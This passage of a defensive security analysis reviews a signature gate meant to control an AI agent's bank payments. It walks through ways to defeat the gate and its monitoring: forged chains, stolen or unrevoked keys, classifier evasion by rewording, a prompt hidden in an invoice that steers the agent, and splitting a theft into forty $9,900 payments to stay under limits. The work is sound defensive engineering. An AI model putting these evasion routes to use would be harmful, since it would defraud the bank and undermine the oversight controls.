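Campbell chose both schemes because a large quantum computer could break the older ones, RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. He assumes for planning purposes that such a machine will arrive between 2028 and 2033, but says this is not a forecast. On 1 December, *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) still described these machines as a technology of the future.

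Campbell adds that attackers can store encrypted data today and decrypt it once they have a quantum computer. This is a reason to replace vulnerable encryption soon, but it matters little for payment records. Someone who learned to forge the issuer's signature in 2032 could not use it to release a payment under a certificate that expired in 2026. They might still be able to fabricate old records and confuse an investigation, so the audit log needs protection that doesn't depend on those signatures.

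AI has become a more immediate test of these assumptions. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One was on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used shared-key cipher, and the other was on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that the US standards institute NIST was considering. CyberScoop reported that the HAWK attack exploits a symmetry in the scheme's lattice and that HAWK would need keys twice as long to stay as secure. Neither attack affected a system in use, and Campbell's design doesn't include HAWK.

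A result from November is more relevant to the issuer. An internal research version of Claude found a quantum algorithm for attacking module lattices, the structured lattices that ML-DSA is based on, and Anthropic published it with computer-checked proofs. Cryptographers had expected quantum attacks to become very much harder as such a scheme is enlarged, but with the new algorithm the difficulty grows far more slowly.

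The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) nevertheless concludes that the new attack on the current standards needs vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already far out of reach. Martin reports the group's estimate that the attack needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even at the lowest security levels. Cryptographers generally consider 2¹²⁸ operations impossible in practice. Anthropic found no improvement for ordinary computers, and three of its four papers support the security of lattice cryptography. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, also finds that the algorithms don't break lattice cryptography. The attack doesn't apply to SLH-DSA, which doesn't use lattices.

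So an attacker still can't forge the issuer's signatures this way, but the margin is less certain than it was in April. The review group expects the attack to improve and can't say whether it will work against the sizes in use. It advises organisations to choose the highest security level each application can support. For ML-DSA that is ML-DSA-87, which would add 1,318 bytes to each of the bank's records, or 6.6 MB an hour. The bank can easily handle the extra data, but ML-DSA-87 isn't on the gate's list, so a bank that follows the advice departs from Campbell's specification. The National Security Agency's 2022 algorithm list, written for the systems whose requirements Campbell wants to meet, also calls for the highest level.

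A further warning came in December, when Inquisitr's *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math weaknesses* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found weaknesses in some existing internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. That week the National Security Agency had told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist quantum computers. According to CircleID's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Cryptographic Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing*, the companies have not named the affected algorithms but say that NIST's post-quantum standards, which include both of Campbell's schemes, are unaffected. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, adds that the companies will not publish their methods, so outsiders have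 to trust that assurance.

### Cryptography outside the two schemes

Campbell's exclusions mention only ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, but the gate also depends on other cryptography. He suggests delivering the root's public key to the gates through the organisation's existing certificate system, which in many companies still uses RSA or elliptic curves. If the undisclosed weaknesses affect that system, an attacker might be able to install a different root key, and the attacker's records would then pass every later check. The root's public key is only 48 bytes (96 hexadecimal characters), so two employees can compare it by eye at each gate. The bank should also find out which algorithms protect the gate's software updates and the connection between the two planes.

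Another unstated assumption is that an attacker can't make two payment files with the same hash. An attacker who controls the compute plane writes the payment file, and could try to prepare one version for $8,400 and another for $60,000 with the same hash. If this worked, the issuer would sign for the small payment and the gate would accept the large one. Making such a pair is easier than finding a second file to match a hash that someone else has chosen, though nobody knows a practical way to do it for the hash functions Campbell allows. The threat model should state this assumption. *SLH-DSA for JOSE and COSE* (Prorock, Steele and Tschofenig, 2026) recommends that applications signing a hash instead of the content specify which hash functions they permit.

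That document also shows a practical problem with the root. Campbell writes that his algorithm identifiers align with the draft COSE standards. The ML-DSA specification by Prorock and Steele became a published IETF document in May, so ML-DSA is no longer a problem. The SLH-DSA specification was still a draft in July. The March draft by Prorock and colleagues, which Campbell cites, defines identifiers for three versions of SLH-DSA, all at the lowest security level, and the July draft keeps two of them. Neither draft includes SLH-DSA-SHA2-192s.

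A bank that buys its HSM and its gates from different suppliers may find that each supplier has invented its own identifier for the root's algorithm. The gates would then reject genuine certificates, which would be only an inconvenience unless a hurried engineer turned off the algorithm check to get payments moving. The bank could agree on a private identifier with both suppliers in advance, or use SLH-DSA-SHA2-128s, which the draft does cover and which halves the signature's size but lowers the security level.

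### When the verifier is wrong

A bug in the program that checks signatures can let forgeries through even when the signature scheme is sound. In April 2022 the security researcher Neil Madden disclosed that Java versions 15 to 18 accepted an elliptic-curve signature made up entirely of zeros as valid for any message under any key. The standard requires verifiers to reject zeros, but Java's developers had left out that check.

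With a similar bug in the gate's ML-DSA library, an attacker could write a record for a $60,000 payment, attach a copy of the issuer's certificate and fill the signature field with a value the faulty library accepts. The hash would match because the attacker computed it, and the transaction number would be new. The gate would release the payment even though the root key was safe in its HSM, the issuer had signed nothing and ML-DSA was unbroken. A formal proof of the protocol would not reveal the bug.

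For most banks, a bug like this is a more realistic threat than a new attack on lattices. An attacker can download a widely used verification library and have an AI search it for weeks without touching the bank's network. In Irregular's tests, a leading model has already found previously unknown flaws in widely deployed software. The trusted base should therefore list the verification library by name and version.

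The bank can depend less on any one library by running two written by different teams and requiring both to accept the signature. An attacker then needs a forgery that both accept. A second full check would roughly double the verification time, which the bank can tolerate. A disagreement between the libraries is also a useful warning, because both should accept any genuine signature.

### Replacing an algorithm without allowing downgrades

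The events of 2026 are a reason to make algorithms easy to replace, as the review group recommends. But each extra algorithm that a gate can accept gives attackers another target. *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026) resolves this conflict by giving up easy replacement. It describes a system for small companies with one fixed set of algorithms, no negotiation and no older fallback, and acknowledges that this makes the system less flexible. That may suit a small company, but if a bank's only record-signing algorithm failed, the bank would have to stop its payments until engineers had updated every gate.

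The bank can have both if only the authority plane can change the list. The bank installs the replacement verifier in every gate in advance but leaves it switched off. The root then signs a new list with a higher number than the last one, and each gate refuses any list with a lower number than the one it holds. The issuer starts signing with the new algorithm. After 48 hours, when the last old record has expired, the root signs another list that removes the old algorithm. No record or request from the compute plane affects which algorithm a gate uses.

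During those 48 hours the gate accepts both algorithms, so it is only as strong as the weaker one. This is acceptable in a planned replacement. If attackers can already forge signatures with the old algorithm, the bank has to remove it at once, which makes up to 240,000 unused records invalid. The issuer must then sign new records for every payment still waiting, which is another reason to keep the validity period short.

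A gate that requires two signatures on every record avoids the rush. An attacker then has to break both schemes, so the gate is as strong as the stronger one. An IETF draft defines such pairs for COSE, including ML-DSA-65 with an elliptic-curve signature. That pair adds little to the record's size, but once a quantum computer can break elliptic curves, only ML-DSA still protects the record. Pairing ML-DSA with SLH-DSA would give better protection, but it would add about 16 KB to each record and make signing much slower. With either pair, the gate's list must contain only the combination. If the gate still accepts ML-DSA alone, an attacker who has broken ML-DSA can omit the other signature.

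## Stolen keys, from the issuer to the root

The gate accepts whatever a thief signs with a stolen key, so the thief doesn't need to replay a record or find a weak algorithm. A thief can authorize payments with the issuer's key or appoint new issuers with the root key. An attacker can gain a level of power between these two by tricking or bribing the root key's operators into signing a certificate for a false issuer.

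| What the attacker has | What it allows | When it stops working, under Campbell's steps | How the bank could notice | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The issuer's key | Signing records in the issuer's name | When the certificate expires, after up to 90 days | The gate releases a payment that the issuer has no note of signing | Withdraw the certificate and give the issuer a new key |
| A certificate for a false issuer | Signing records with the attacker's own key | On whatever expiry date the certificate contains | The certificate matches no approved use of the root key | Withdraw the certificate and find out who approved it |
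| The root key | Appointing any number of issuers | When the bank has replaced the root's public key in every gate | The same mismatch | Create a new root and install it in every gate through a separate channel |

Campbell lists both thefts as failure modes. He says a thief with the issuer's key can sign only within the issuer's permission scope, and only until the bank replaces the key or the certificate expires. If nobody notices the theft, the thief has the certificate's full validity period, which is months. Campbell gives no such limit for the root key and calls its loss catastrophic.

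The limit on the issuer matters more from day to day, because Campbell lets the bank keep the issuer's key in a software vault, where it is easier to steal. But the gate's twelve steps don't enforce the limit on scope or reject a key that the bank has replaced.

### Replacing the issuer's key

Suppose a thief copies the issuer's key just after the root has certified it for 90 days, and the bank finds out six hours later. The bank creates a new key, and the root signs a certificate for it. The gates accept records signed with the new key, but they also keep accepting records the thief signs with the old one. This is because the old certificate still has a genuine root signature and almost 90 days left, and no step checks whether the bank has withdrawn it.

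At 5,000 an hour, the thief could get 10.8 million forged payments through the gate in 90 days. If the bank could make the gates refuse the old certificate after six hours, the total would be 30,000. Replacing the key wouldn't reduce the 10.8 million if the gates still accepted the old certificate.

Campbell's monitoring system can order a "Halt", which makes the gates reject releases without waiting for a person to approve. That would stop the thief, but it would also stop every supplier payment, and none of the twelve steps makes the gate check for a Halt. Some other designs include such a check. In *ORPRG Permit Receipts* (2026), an Internet-Draft about controlling agents' actions, the verifier allows an action only if it passes checks on evidence about the issuer, the current epoch and recency, as well as the scope and replay checks.

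The draft US guidance *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) sets a baseline lifetime for login tokens and allows flexibility where an operator can revoke them or detect a compromise. By the same reasoning, a bank that can't withdraw a certificate should give it a short lifetime. Weekly certificates would cut the worst case to 840,000 payments, but several people would have to meet every week to use the root key.

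A better repair is a status list. Every five minutes, a separate status key, kept in the authority plane, signs a numbered list of the issuer certificates in force. The gate refuses any certificate that isn't on the latest list, and releases nothing if that list is more than ten minutes old. A thief can use a certificate for at most ten minutes after it is withdrawn, which is enough for about 830 payments at the normal rate. An attacker who blocks the lists can stop the bank's payments but gains no extra time. Someone who steals the status key can stop payments or keep a withdrawn certificate on the list, but can't sign a payment or appoint an issuer.

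The status list gives the bank a number for its threat model. *The Revocation Horizon*, a May 2026 preprint by Saurabh Deochake, has a similar aim and treats revocation as a mathematically bounded quantity instead of a matter of policy.

Old keys can cause harm long after their owners should have disabled them. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that a leaked, unrevoked master key led to stolen access tokens and a software release with a backdoor. Although this was an access key rather than a signing key, the failure was the same. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Ryan Galluzzo of NIST advises companies to fully invalidate and destroy signing keys after replacing them.

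The bank also should not rely on expiry alone, because a certificate's end date protects it only if the gate's code enforces that date correctly. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore, a system for signing software, that turned a single stolen login token into permanent signing access.

### Limits that the gate never compares

The root's certificate for the bank's issuer covers payments under $10,000 to registered suppliers. Step 6 checks the payment against the scope in the payment record, but no step checks that this scope lies within the certificate's. The thief writes the payment record and can give it any scope.

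A thief with the issuer's key could therefore authorize a payment of $60,000 by writing a record that permits large payments. If the bank's customer database is behind another gate with the same root key installed, the thief could sign for that too. The thief could also avoid step 10, which stops unattended agents from taking actions reserved for people, by writing a human role in the record instead of "autonomous". Campbell's statement that the damage stays within the issuer's scope is true only if the gate compares the two scopes.

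The missing rule is short. If *r*₀ is the payment record, *r*₁ is the certificate above it, and so on up to the certificate *r*ₙ that the root signed, the gate should require:

> scope(r₀) ⊆ scope(r₁) ⊆ … ⊆ scope(rₙ)

Every target system and class of action in a record must also appear in the record above it, and no amount limit may be higher than the limit there. The gate should compare the roles in the same way, so that an issuer certified only for unattended agents can't sign as if a person had taken part. The gate should also set its own maximum period for certificates. Otherwise someone who deceives the root's operators once could get a certificate that lasts ten years.

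In 2023 hackers got into government email because a comparison of this kind was missing. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, reported in 2024 that a group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had obtained a Microsoft signing key. The key dated from 2016 and was meant only for logins to consumer accounts, but Microsoft's business email service also accepted logins signed with it. The group got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

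Expiry failed in this case too. Microsoft had been replacing these keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after a replacement contributed to an outage. As a result, a key that was due for retirement still worked two years later. The board found that Microsoft didn't know how or when the group got the key.

The case influenced US guidance. *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the final token guidance, published in September, cites an attack whose details match this one. The draft by Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommends limiting the scope of trust in each signing key, so that a stolen key does less damage. Campbell's format has a field for this limit, and the gate only has to use it.

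### A payment record that works as a certificate

A related gap is more serious, because an attacker can use it without stealing any key from the authority plane. Campbell allows longer chains, such as the one through a regional office, but no step checks whether the recipient of a record is allowed to sign further records. An attacker who controls the agent's software could do the following:

1. Request a genuine record for an ordinary $8,400 payment. Like every record, it contains its recipient's public key, which here belongs to the agent's software.
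2. Use the software's private key to sign a new record for a $60,000 payment to the attacker's account, naming the genuine record as its parent.
3. Send the gate the $60,000 instruction with the new record, the genuine record and the issuer's certificate.

Every link in this chain is valid. The root signed the certificate, the issuer signed the genuine record, and the recipient named in the genuine record signed the new one. From step 6 on, the gate compares only the new record with the instruction, and the attacker wrote both. With one genuine record, the attacker could forge any number of payments for 48 hours, and the agent receives 5,000 genuine records an hour.

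The attack works only if the agent's software holds an ML-DSA key whose public half appears in its records, a detail the specification leaves open. Campbell requires the public-key field and describes the recipient as part of the compute plane, but doesn't explain what the agent uses its key for. If the bank fills the field with a key that nobody holds, the attack fails. Campbell also writes that issuers sign the payment records, so he clearly doesn't intend an agent to authorize itself. But a gate built exactly from his steps wouldn't stop an agent from doing so, and the guarantee would then fail against an attacker he explicitly includes.

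Web browsers have had the same flaw. In 2002 the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike showed that Internet Explorer let the owner of any ordinary website certificate sign a certificate for another site. The browser didn't check a field that marks which certificates may sign others.

Campbell's format needs a similar mark, and the gate should refuse any record whose parent doesn't have it. The bank has no regional offices, so the gate can also refuse any chain that isn't exactly two records long. Comparing scopes wouldn't be enough, because the attacker could stay within the genuine record's scope and still sign for thousands of false payments of $9,900 each.

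The early-access abstract of Campbell's journal version doesn't mention revocation, the comparison of scopes, or limits on who may sign. A bank should check the full article for all three before it builds a gate.

### Noticing a thief who keeps to the normal rate

Campbell expects the bank to notice a stolen issuer key from an unusual rate of issuance in the audit log. But a thief with a copy of the key can sign records on their own computer, and the bank can't see them until they reach a gate. If the thief also controls the compute plane, they can hold back one genuine payment for each forged one, so the gate still receives 5,000 payments an hour.

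Suppliers would complain within days if thousands of payments went missing, so a patient thief would steal less at a time. Adding 50 forged payments an hour would raise the rate by only 1%, well within ordinary variation, but would total 108,000 payments over 90 days.

Galluzzo told Fierce Network that a compromised signing key makes attacks "much, much more challenging" to detect, because the forgeries look legitimate. The bank can't identify a forged record by examining it, but it can check whether the issuer itself signed it. Each time the issuer signs a record, it should add the record's number to a list that the administrators of its key vault can't edit. A program can then compare this list with the gate's log every few minutes. Even the first forged payment will have no matching entry in the list, whatever the rate of payments.

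The gate could also look up each record on the list before releasing the payment. A thief would then need to write to the list as well as steal the key. But payments would stop whenever the list was unavailable. Neither check detects an attacker who gets the real issuer to sign, because the issuer adds those records to the list like any others.

A comparison of this kind exposed part of an attack on DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued website certificates. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated for the Dutch government, found that an intruder entered the company's network in June 2011 and created the first false certificate on 10 July. A daily audit found false certificates on 19 July, and DigiNotar began to revoke them but missed one for Google's sites. Someone used that certificate in August to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar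 revoked it on 29 August, 50 days after the intruder created it.

DigiNotar's signing keys were in hardware modules, but the intruder didn't need to extract them. The certificate servers all belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator's password gave access to all of them. Fox-IT counted at least 531 false certificates and found traces of others that DigiNotar couldn't identify. A company can't add a certificate to a revocation list if it doesn't know the certificate exists, so DigiNotar eventually changed its status service to approve only certificates known to be genuine. For the same reason, the bank's status list should contain the certificates in force, not the withdrawn ones.

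The same approach can reveal false issuers. The bank keeps a list of the certificates it has approved and compares it with those that reach the gate. Campbell's audit log isn't quite suited to this. For each decision it stores one hash of the whole chain, which differs for every payment because each payment has a new record. The gate should also log the certificate's own hash.

Neither Microsoft nor DigiNotar discovered the most damaging misuse itself. State Department analysts noticed the misuse in Microsoft's case through an alert they had written for unusual mailbox access. In DigiNotar's case, it came to light when Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys Google's sites should use, warned a user in Iran. The bank's equivalents are its suppliers and the staff who reconcile its accounts, and it should give them a quick way to report a payment they don't recognise.

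### Losing the root key

A thief with the root key can certify their own issuers for any purpose and any period. The status list might slow them down, but only if the root can't replace the key that signs it. Otherwise the thief can appoint a new status key along with the new issuers. The 90-day limit doesn't help, because the thief can always sign another certificate and each gate's copy of the root's public key never expires.

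Campbell assumes that the attacker doesn't have the root key and also lists its theft as a failure mode. The two are compatible because the assumption defines when the gate's guarantee applies, while the failure mode describes what happens to the bank if the assumption is false. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, makes a similar assumption for a comparable design, guaranteeing that every admitted act has a verified authorization if the system has "intact keys" and meets other conditions. Without the failure mode, a threat model would leave the bank with no plan for the theft, and without the assumption, a reader might think that the gate can withstand it.

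The plan has to cover every gate. Campbell requires a new root key and "out-of-band re-pinning", which means installing the new public key in each gate through a channel that doesn't depend on the old one. The bank can't announce the new key in a message signed by the old root, because the thief can sign such a message too. A gate accepts the thief's certificates until someone updates it, so the bank should stop all its gates first and restart each one after its update. The bank also has to recertify its issuers and replace every unused payment record.

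A gate that can't accept a new root key would be worthless after the old one was stolen. In October 2026 Keystone, which makes hardware wallets (small devices for storing cryptocurrency), announced that an attacker had obtained the key that the wallets use to prove they are genuine. The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026) reports that the factory writes this key into memory that nobody can erase or rewrite, so Keystone will destroy its unsold stock. The key doesn't sign transactions, and Keystone has reported no thefts of cryptocurrency. If a supplier put the bank's root key in this kind of memory, the bank would also have to scrap hardware after a theft. If any administrator could change the key alone, one dishonest employee could install a false root. The bank should make the key replaceable but require two people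 at the gate itself to replace it.

The bank must also decide which past payments to distrust. Keystone told owners that devices delivered before 20 October, the day it found the intrusion, are genuine if they pass the check. According to The Hacker News, Keystone hasn't said when the attacker first got in. The bank shouldn't use the date it discovered the theft as its cutoff. If it doesn't know when the thief took the root key, it should start from the last date it can show the key was safe and compare every payment since then with its own invoices.

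A backup root would make recovery faster. The bank creates a second root key in advance, stores it at another site and installs its public half in every gate. The gates accept only one kind of message signed with it, an order to retire the main root and use a named replacement. After a theft, the bank can send this order over the network instead of visiting every gate. But the backup key needs at least as much protection as the main one, because a thief who stole it could name a replacement of their own.

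### Dividing the root's power

Campbell's rule that several people must approve each use of the root key stops one dishonest employee, but there is still only one key, held in one device. A flaw in the device, or a secret copy made when the key was created, would bypass the approvals.

In a 2010 paper on survivable key compromise, Justin Samuel, Nick Mathewson, Justin Cappos and Roger Dingledine proposed a different approach for software updates, which became The Update Framework (TUF). They limited what an attacker could do with any stolen key, instead of trying to make one key impossible to steal. TUF gives separate keys to separate roles. The root role names the keys for the other roles, and the targets role signs the hashes of the files that users may install. The timestamp role frequently signs a short-lived statement of what is current, so its key has to be online. A thief with only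 the timestamp key can delay updates but can't make anyone install a malicious file.

At the bank, the issuer corresponds to the targets role and the status key to the timestamp role. An administrator who runs the key vault, the list of signed records and the status service can copy the issuer's key, add false entries to the list and keep the certificate in force. The bank should therefore have a different team run each of these three systems.

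TUF also lets a role require signatures from several keys. Five people at the bank could each hold a root key on their own device, and the gate would accept an issuer's certificate only if three of them had signed it. An attacker with two of the keys couldn't get a certificate accepted, and the bank could lose two keys and still operate. In general, if the gate requires *k* signatures from *n* keys, the bank can tolerate *k* − 1 stolen keys or *n* − *k* lost ones.

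If each of the five keys had an independent 5% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of a thief getting at least three would be about 0.12%. In practice the thefts wouldn't be fully independent, because devices of the same model share flaws and people in the same office share a building and a manager. The bank should therefore use at least two suppliers and several sites.

This arrangement also lets the bank recover from most thefts of a root key. In TUF, a new list of root keys needs enough signatures from the old keys as well as the new ones. If a thief takes one or two of the bank's five keys, the remaining holders can sign a list that replaces the stolen keys, and every gate can accept it over the network. The bank has to update the gates by hand only if the thief gets three.

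Campbell's format would need to change, because its signature envelope, COSE_Sign1, holds only one signature. The related COSE_Sign holds several. Three signatures of the root's type come to about 49 KB per certificate, which is manageable because the gate can cache the result of the check. Cryptographers can also split a key into shares, so that several holders jointly produce one ordinary signature and the gate doesn't have to change. But keys for hash-based schemes such as SLH-DSA are much harder to split this way than keys for some older schemes, so separate keys are simpler.

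The issuer can't work this way, because three people can't approve 5,000 payments an hour. A second issuer run by different people can add a signature, but this helps against insiders only if the second issuer checks each payment itself. If it signs whatever the first issuer has signed, an attacker who controls the first issuer gets both signatures.

### Holders who are deceived or coerced

Requiring three signatures doesn't help if all three people unknowingly sign a false certificate. This can happen if they all rely on one laptop to display what they are signing, because an attacker who controls the laptop can show them the issuer's real key and send a different one to their signing devices. Each signer should compare the key's hash, scope and dates on their own device's screen with a copy that arrived separately.

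A criminal can get one signature by threatening one holder or that person's family. To get three, the criminal must find and threaten three people before any of them raises the alarm. The bank can make this harder by keeping the holders' names confidential. It can also set the gates to reject a new certificate until it has been on the status list for 24 hours, which gives a coerced holder, or a colleague who sees an unexpected certificate, time to stop it.

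The delay does no harm when the bank renews a certificate on schedule. But if someone steals the issuer's key, the bank needs a new certificate urgently, and payments would stop for a day while it waits. The bank can avoid this by certifying a spare issuer in advance and keeping the spare's key offline.

These measures don't make the root safe from an OC5 operation, which has the people and money to approach all five holders at once. At OC3, the bank can claim that no two holders, whether dishonest, deceived or under threat, can appoint an issuer. That claim also depends on who can change the three-signature requirement. If one administrator can reconfigure a gate to accept a single signature, an attacker needs to coerce only that administrator.

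## When a valid authorization covers a harmful output

An attacker who can get the issuer to sign a harmful payment doesn't need to steal the issuer's key. The record is genuine, the hash matches, and the payment appears on the issuer's list of signed records. Whether this attack works depends on how the issuer decides what to sign, and Campbell doesn't specify a rule for that decision.

### What the issuer knows when it signs

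Campbell doesn't say whether a request for a record must include the payment instruction itself. An engineer could reasonably send only its hash, since the record needs nothing more. The issuer then couldn't tell an $8,400 payment to a real supplier from a $9,900 payment to a shell company that a thief got onto the supplier register.

If the issuer signs every hash it receives, the gate's formal guarantee still holds, but the issuer's authorization of a payment shows only that software on the compute plane requested it, and an attacker may control that software. Outsiders who can't reach the issuer still can't get records, nobody can use a record twice, and the gate still rejects payments outside the permitted class of action, but an attacker who controls the software can choose every payment within that class.

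The issuer can't trust the other details in a request either. If it copies the role field from the request, an attacker can claim a human role and pass step 10, which reserves some actions for people. The issuer has to establish the role itself, for example by having the employee log in directly to the authority plane.

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy", from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, for a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its own authority. To avoid becoming one, the issuer should receive the whole instruction, compute the hash itself, and compare the payment with records that the compute plane can't change. If the agent's software supplies both the payment and the invoice, an attacker can make them match.

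Das's Internet-Drafts require more checks before authorization than Campbell does. *Execution-Finality Protocol Layer* (2026) lists purpose, destination, jurisdiction, freshness, revocation, the current policy epoch and the integrity of the running software. A bank that runs all seven checks can still approve a fraudulent payment. If the shell company sends an invoice for work it never did, the purpose is a supplier payment, the destination is approved and the software is intact, so the bank also has to check whether it owes the money.

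An employee can exploit a weak issuer without attacking any software, for example by giving the agent an invoice from a relative's company. Accountants have long compared each invoice with a purchase order and a delivery receipt, and had different people create these documents. An issuer that makes the same comparison will refuse the relative's invoice unless the employee has recruited colleagues. For payments, Campbell therefore goes too far in arguing that only continuous monitoring can detect this kind of misuse by authorized users. Monitoring is more useful for payments that have no independent paperwork.

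An outsider can also hide an instruction in an invoice so that the agent makes the request. The bank can't rely on screening invoices for such instructions. Thiergart and colleagues require automated detection and human review of all outside data that enters their protected network, but they consider reliable detection an unsolved research problem.

### Four ways to decide

The bank can base the issuer's decision on fixed rules, a separate AI classifier, human approval, limits on totals, or a combination of these. Each adds to the trusted base.

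| The issuer signs if | Added to the trusted base | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The payment matches the bank's records under fixed rules | The rules, the program that reads the payment, the records and everyone who can edit them | The rules don't cover the fraud, or someone has put a false entry in the records |
| A separate AI classifier finds nothing suspicious | The classifier, its instructions and the software that runs it | The attacker rewords the request until it passes |
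| A person approves the payment | The person and the device that shows them the payment | The person is tired, under threat or looking at a false display |
| The payment keeps a running total within its limit | The stored totals, the clock and the way the bank groups payments | The thief stays below the limit or spreads the payments across groups |

The issuer should rely mainly on fixed rules because engineers can test them thoroughly. It could require a registered supplier, an approved order with enough money left on it, and an account number that matches the register. If a criminal poses as a supplier and persuades staff to change the supplier's account number in the register, a payment to the criminal will pass all three checks. The bank needs a separate rule for changes to the register, such as phoning the supplier on a number the bank already had.

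A classifier might notice something that no rule mentions, such as a cleaning company's invoice for computer parts. But similar checkers let bad answers through in the tests by Kadir and by Alpay and Alpay. An attacker can also reword a refused request and try again. If the classifier has an independent 90% chance of catching each attempt, the probability that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The issuer should therefore stop serving an agent after a few refusals and alert someone.

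The bank can make a classifier safer by allowing it only to refuse payments, so that an attacker who fools it gains nothing the fixed rules didn't already allow. The classifier should also use a different model from the agent's, because an instruction hidden in an invoice may deceive two copies of one model in the same way. Even then, if the classifier refuses 1% of good payments, staff have to deal with 50 false alarms an hour.

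Campbell objects that filters on finished outputs act too late, after the dangerous reasoning is complete. The objection is fair when the reasoning itself produces something dangerous, such as a method of breaking into a network. But a payment does no harm until it reaches the payment system, so a check before signing is early enough.

People can't review every payment. Reviewing 5,000 payments an hour at 30 seconds each would keep about 42 people busy without a break. If the bank sends them only the riskiest 1%, such as first payments to new suppliers, one person can review an hour's worth in 25 minutes. But an attacker who knows which features trigger a review will avoid them. Campbell makes this point about human supervision in general, and it applies equally to a limit on single payments.

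### Forty payments of $9,900

Suppose the attacker's shell company is on the register and the attacker wants $396,000. A single payment would exceed the $10,000 limit, so the attacker's software requests forty payments of $9,900, each with its own file, hash and transaction number. The gate releases all forty, and its formal guarantee holds for each one.

The forty payments are only 0.8% of an hour's traffic, so they wouldn't stand out in a count. An attacker who controlled all 5,000 payments could in principle move $49.5 million an hour at $9,900 each without exceeding the $10,000 limit. A limit on each payment restricts the total only if something also restricts the number of payments.

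Campbell recognises this kind of attack and relies on monitoring to catch it. His system checks for outputs that stay just under a review threshold, actions timed to avoid rate alarms, and work that drifts from its declared purpose. If the other monitoring is normal, one of these signs triggers only "Watch", which means keeping more logs and widening the audit. Two signs trigger "Halt". An attacker who sends all forty payments in a burst might show only the first sign, in which case the bank would keep more detailed records of the theft but not stop it. Campbell also leaves the detection thresholds to each operator, and none of the gate's twelve steps checks for a Halt.

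A limit on totals stops most of the theft before the money moves. Let *S(p)* be the total that the issuer has signed for payee *p* in the past 24 hours, and *B(p)* that payee's limit. The issuer signs a new payment of amount *a* only if:

> a + S(p) ≤ B(p)

With a limit of $20,000 per 24 hours, the issuer signs two of the forty payments, totaling $19,800, and refuses the third. The 24 hours should be a moving window, because if the total reset at midnight, the attacker could take $19,800 just before midnight and the same again just after.

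How the bank groups payments matters as much as the size of the limit. A thief with forty shell companies could send one payment to each and stay within every payee's limit. A single limit for the whole bank might not catch the theft either, because it would have to be high enough for normal business. The bank should also keep totals by categories that are harder for a thief to multiply, such as purchase orders or the employees who approved them. If every payment has to fit within the money left on an approved order, a thief can't get more by splitting a payment.

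To keep these totals, the issuer needs protected storage. Copies of the issuer must share one total, and restoring a backup must not lower it. The issuer should also reserve the money when it signs and free it only when the record has expired unused. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026) describes a similar arrangement against attackers who copy a model by collecting many of its outputs. A protected component checks a running total and reserves part of a limited allowance before each sensitive release. The draft doesn't restrict ordinary permitted output, so it doesn't limit what someone can learn from many normal answers.

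Limits control how fast a thief can steal. At $19,800 a day, a thief who goes unnoticed for 90 days takes about $1.8 million from one payee's allowance. If the bank reconciles its accounts every week, the loss is $138,600. An attacker on the compute plane can also delay an honest supplier's real payments by using up its allowance with unwanted requests. This harm is smaller, and the bank may decide to accept it.

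AI chips have a similar weakness. Thiergart and colleagues report that nothing in current commercial designs stops an attacker from combining individually authorized operations to extract data. One research design addresses this by attesting the sequence of tasks as well as each task. The bank could similarly have the issuer examine a whole payment run at once, but suppliers would have to wait for the run to close.

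### What Bybit's signers saw

The largest cryptocurrency theft on record shows how human approval can fail even when the keys are safe. On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit, including 401,347 ether. The money was in a cold wallet, which an exchange keeps offline for safety, and every transfer needed approval from at least three people. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the attackers changed what the signers saw, and the signers unknowingly approved the theft.

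Bybit's signers were making a routine transfer to another of the exchange's wallets through a service called Safe{Wallet}. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* quotes the forensic firm Sygnia, which found that the North Korean group Lazarus had apparently taken over a Safe developer's computer. From there, the attackers changed the web page that Bybit's staff used. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the page showed a legitimate-looking transaction with the intended destination.

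The three approvals added little protection because all three people relied on the same false page. Root-key holders who shared one laptop would have the same problem. For payment reviews, the issuer should send the instruction to a separate device outside the compute plane, and that device should display the payment from the same bytes that the issuer will hash.

Checking the page in advance might not have exposed the attack. The Wilson Center reports that the malicious code acted only on specific Bybit wallets, so other customers would have seen nothing unusual. *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the altered code disappeared from Safe's storage two minutes after the theft. Sygnia confirmed the alteration from a copy in a Chrome browser's cache. The bank should therefore keep its own record of what each reviewer's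 device displayed.

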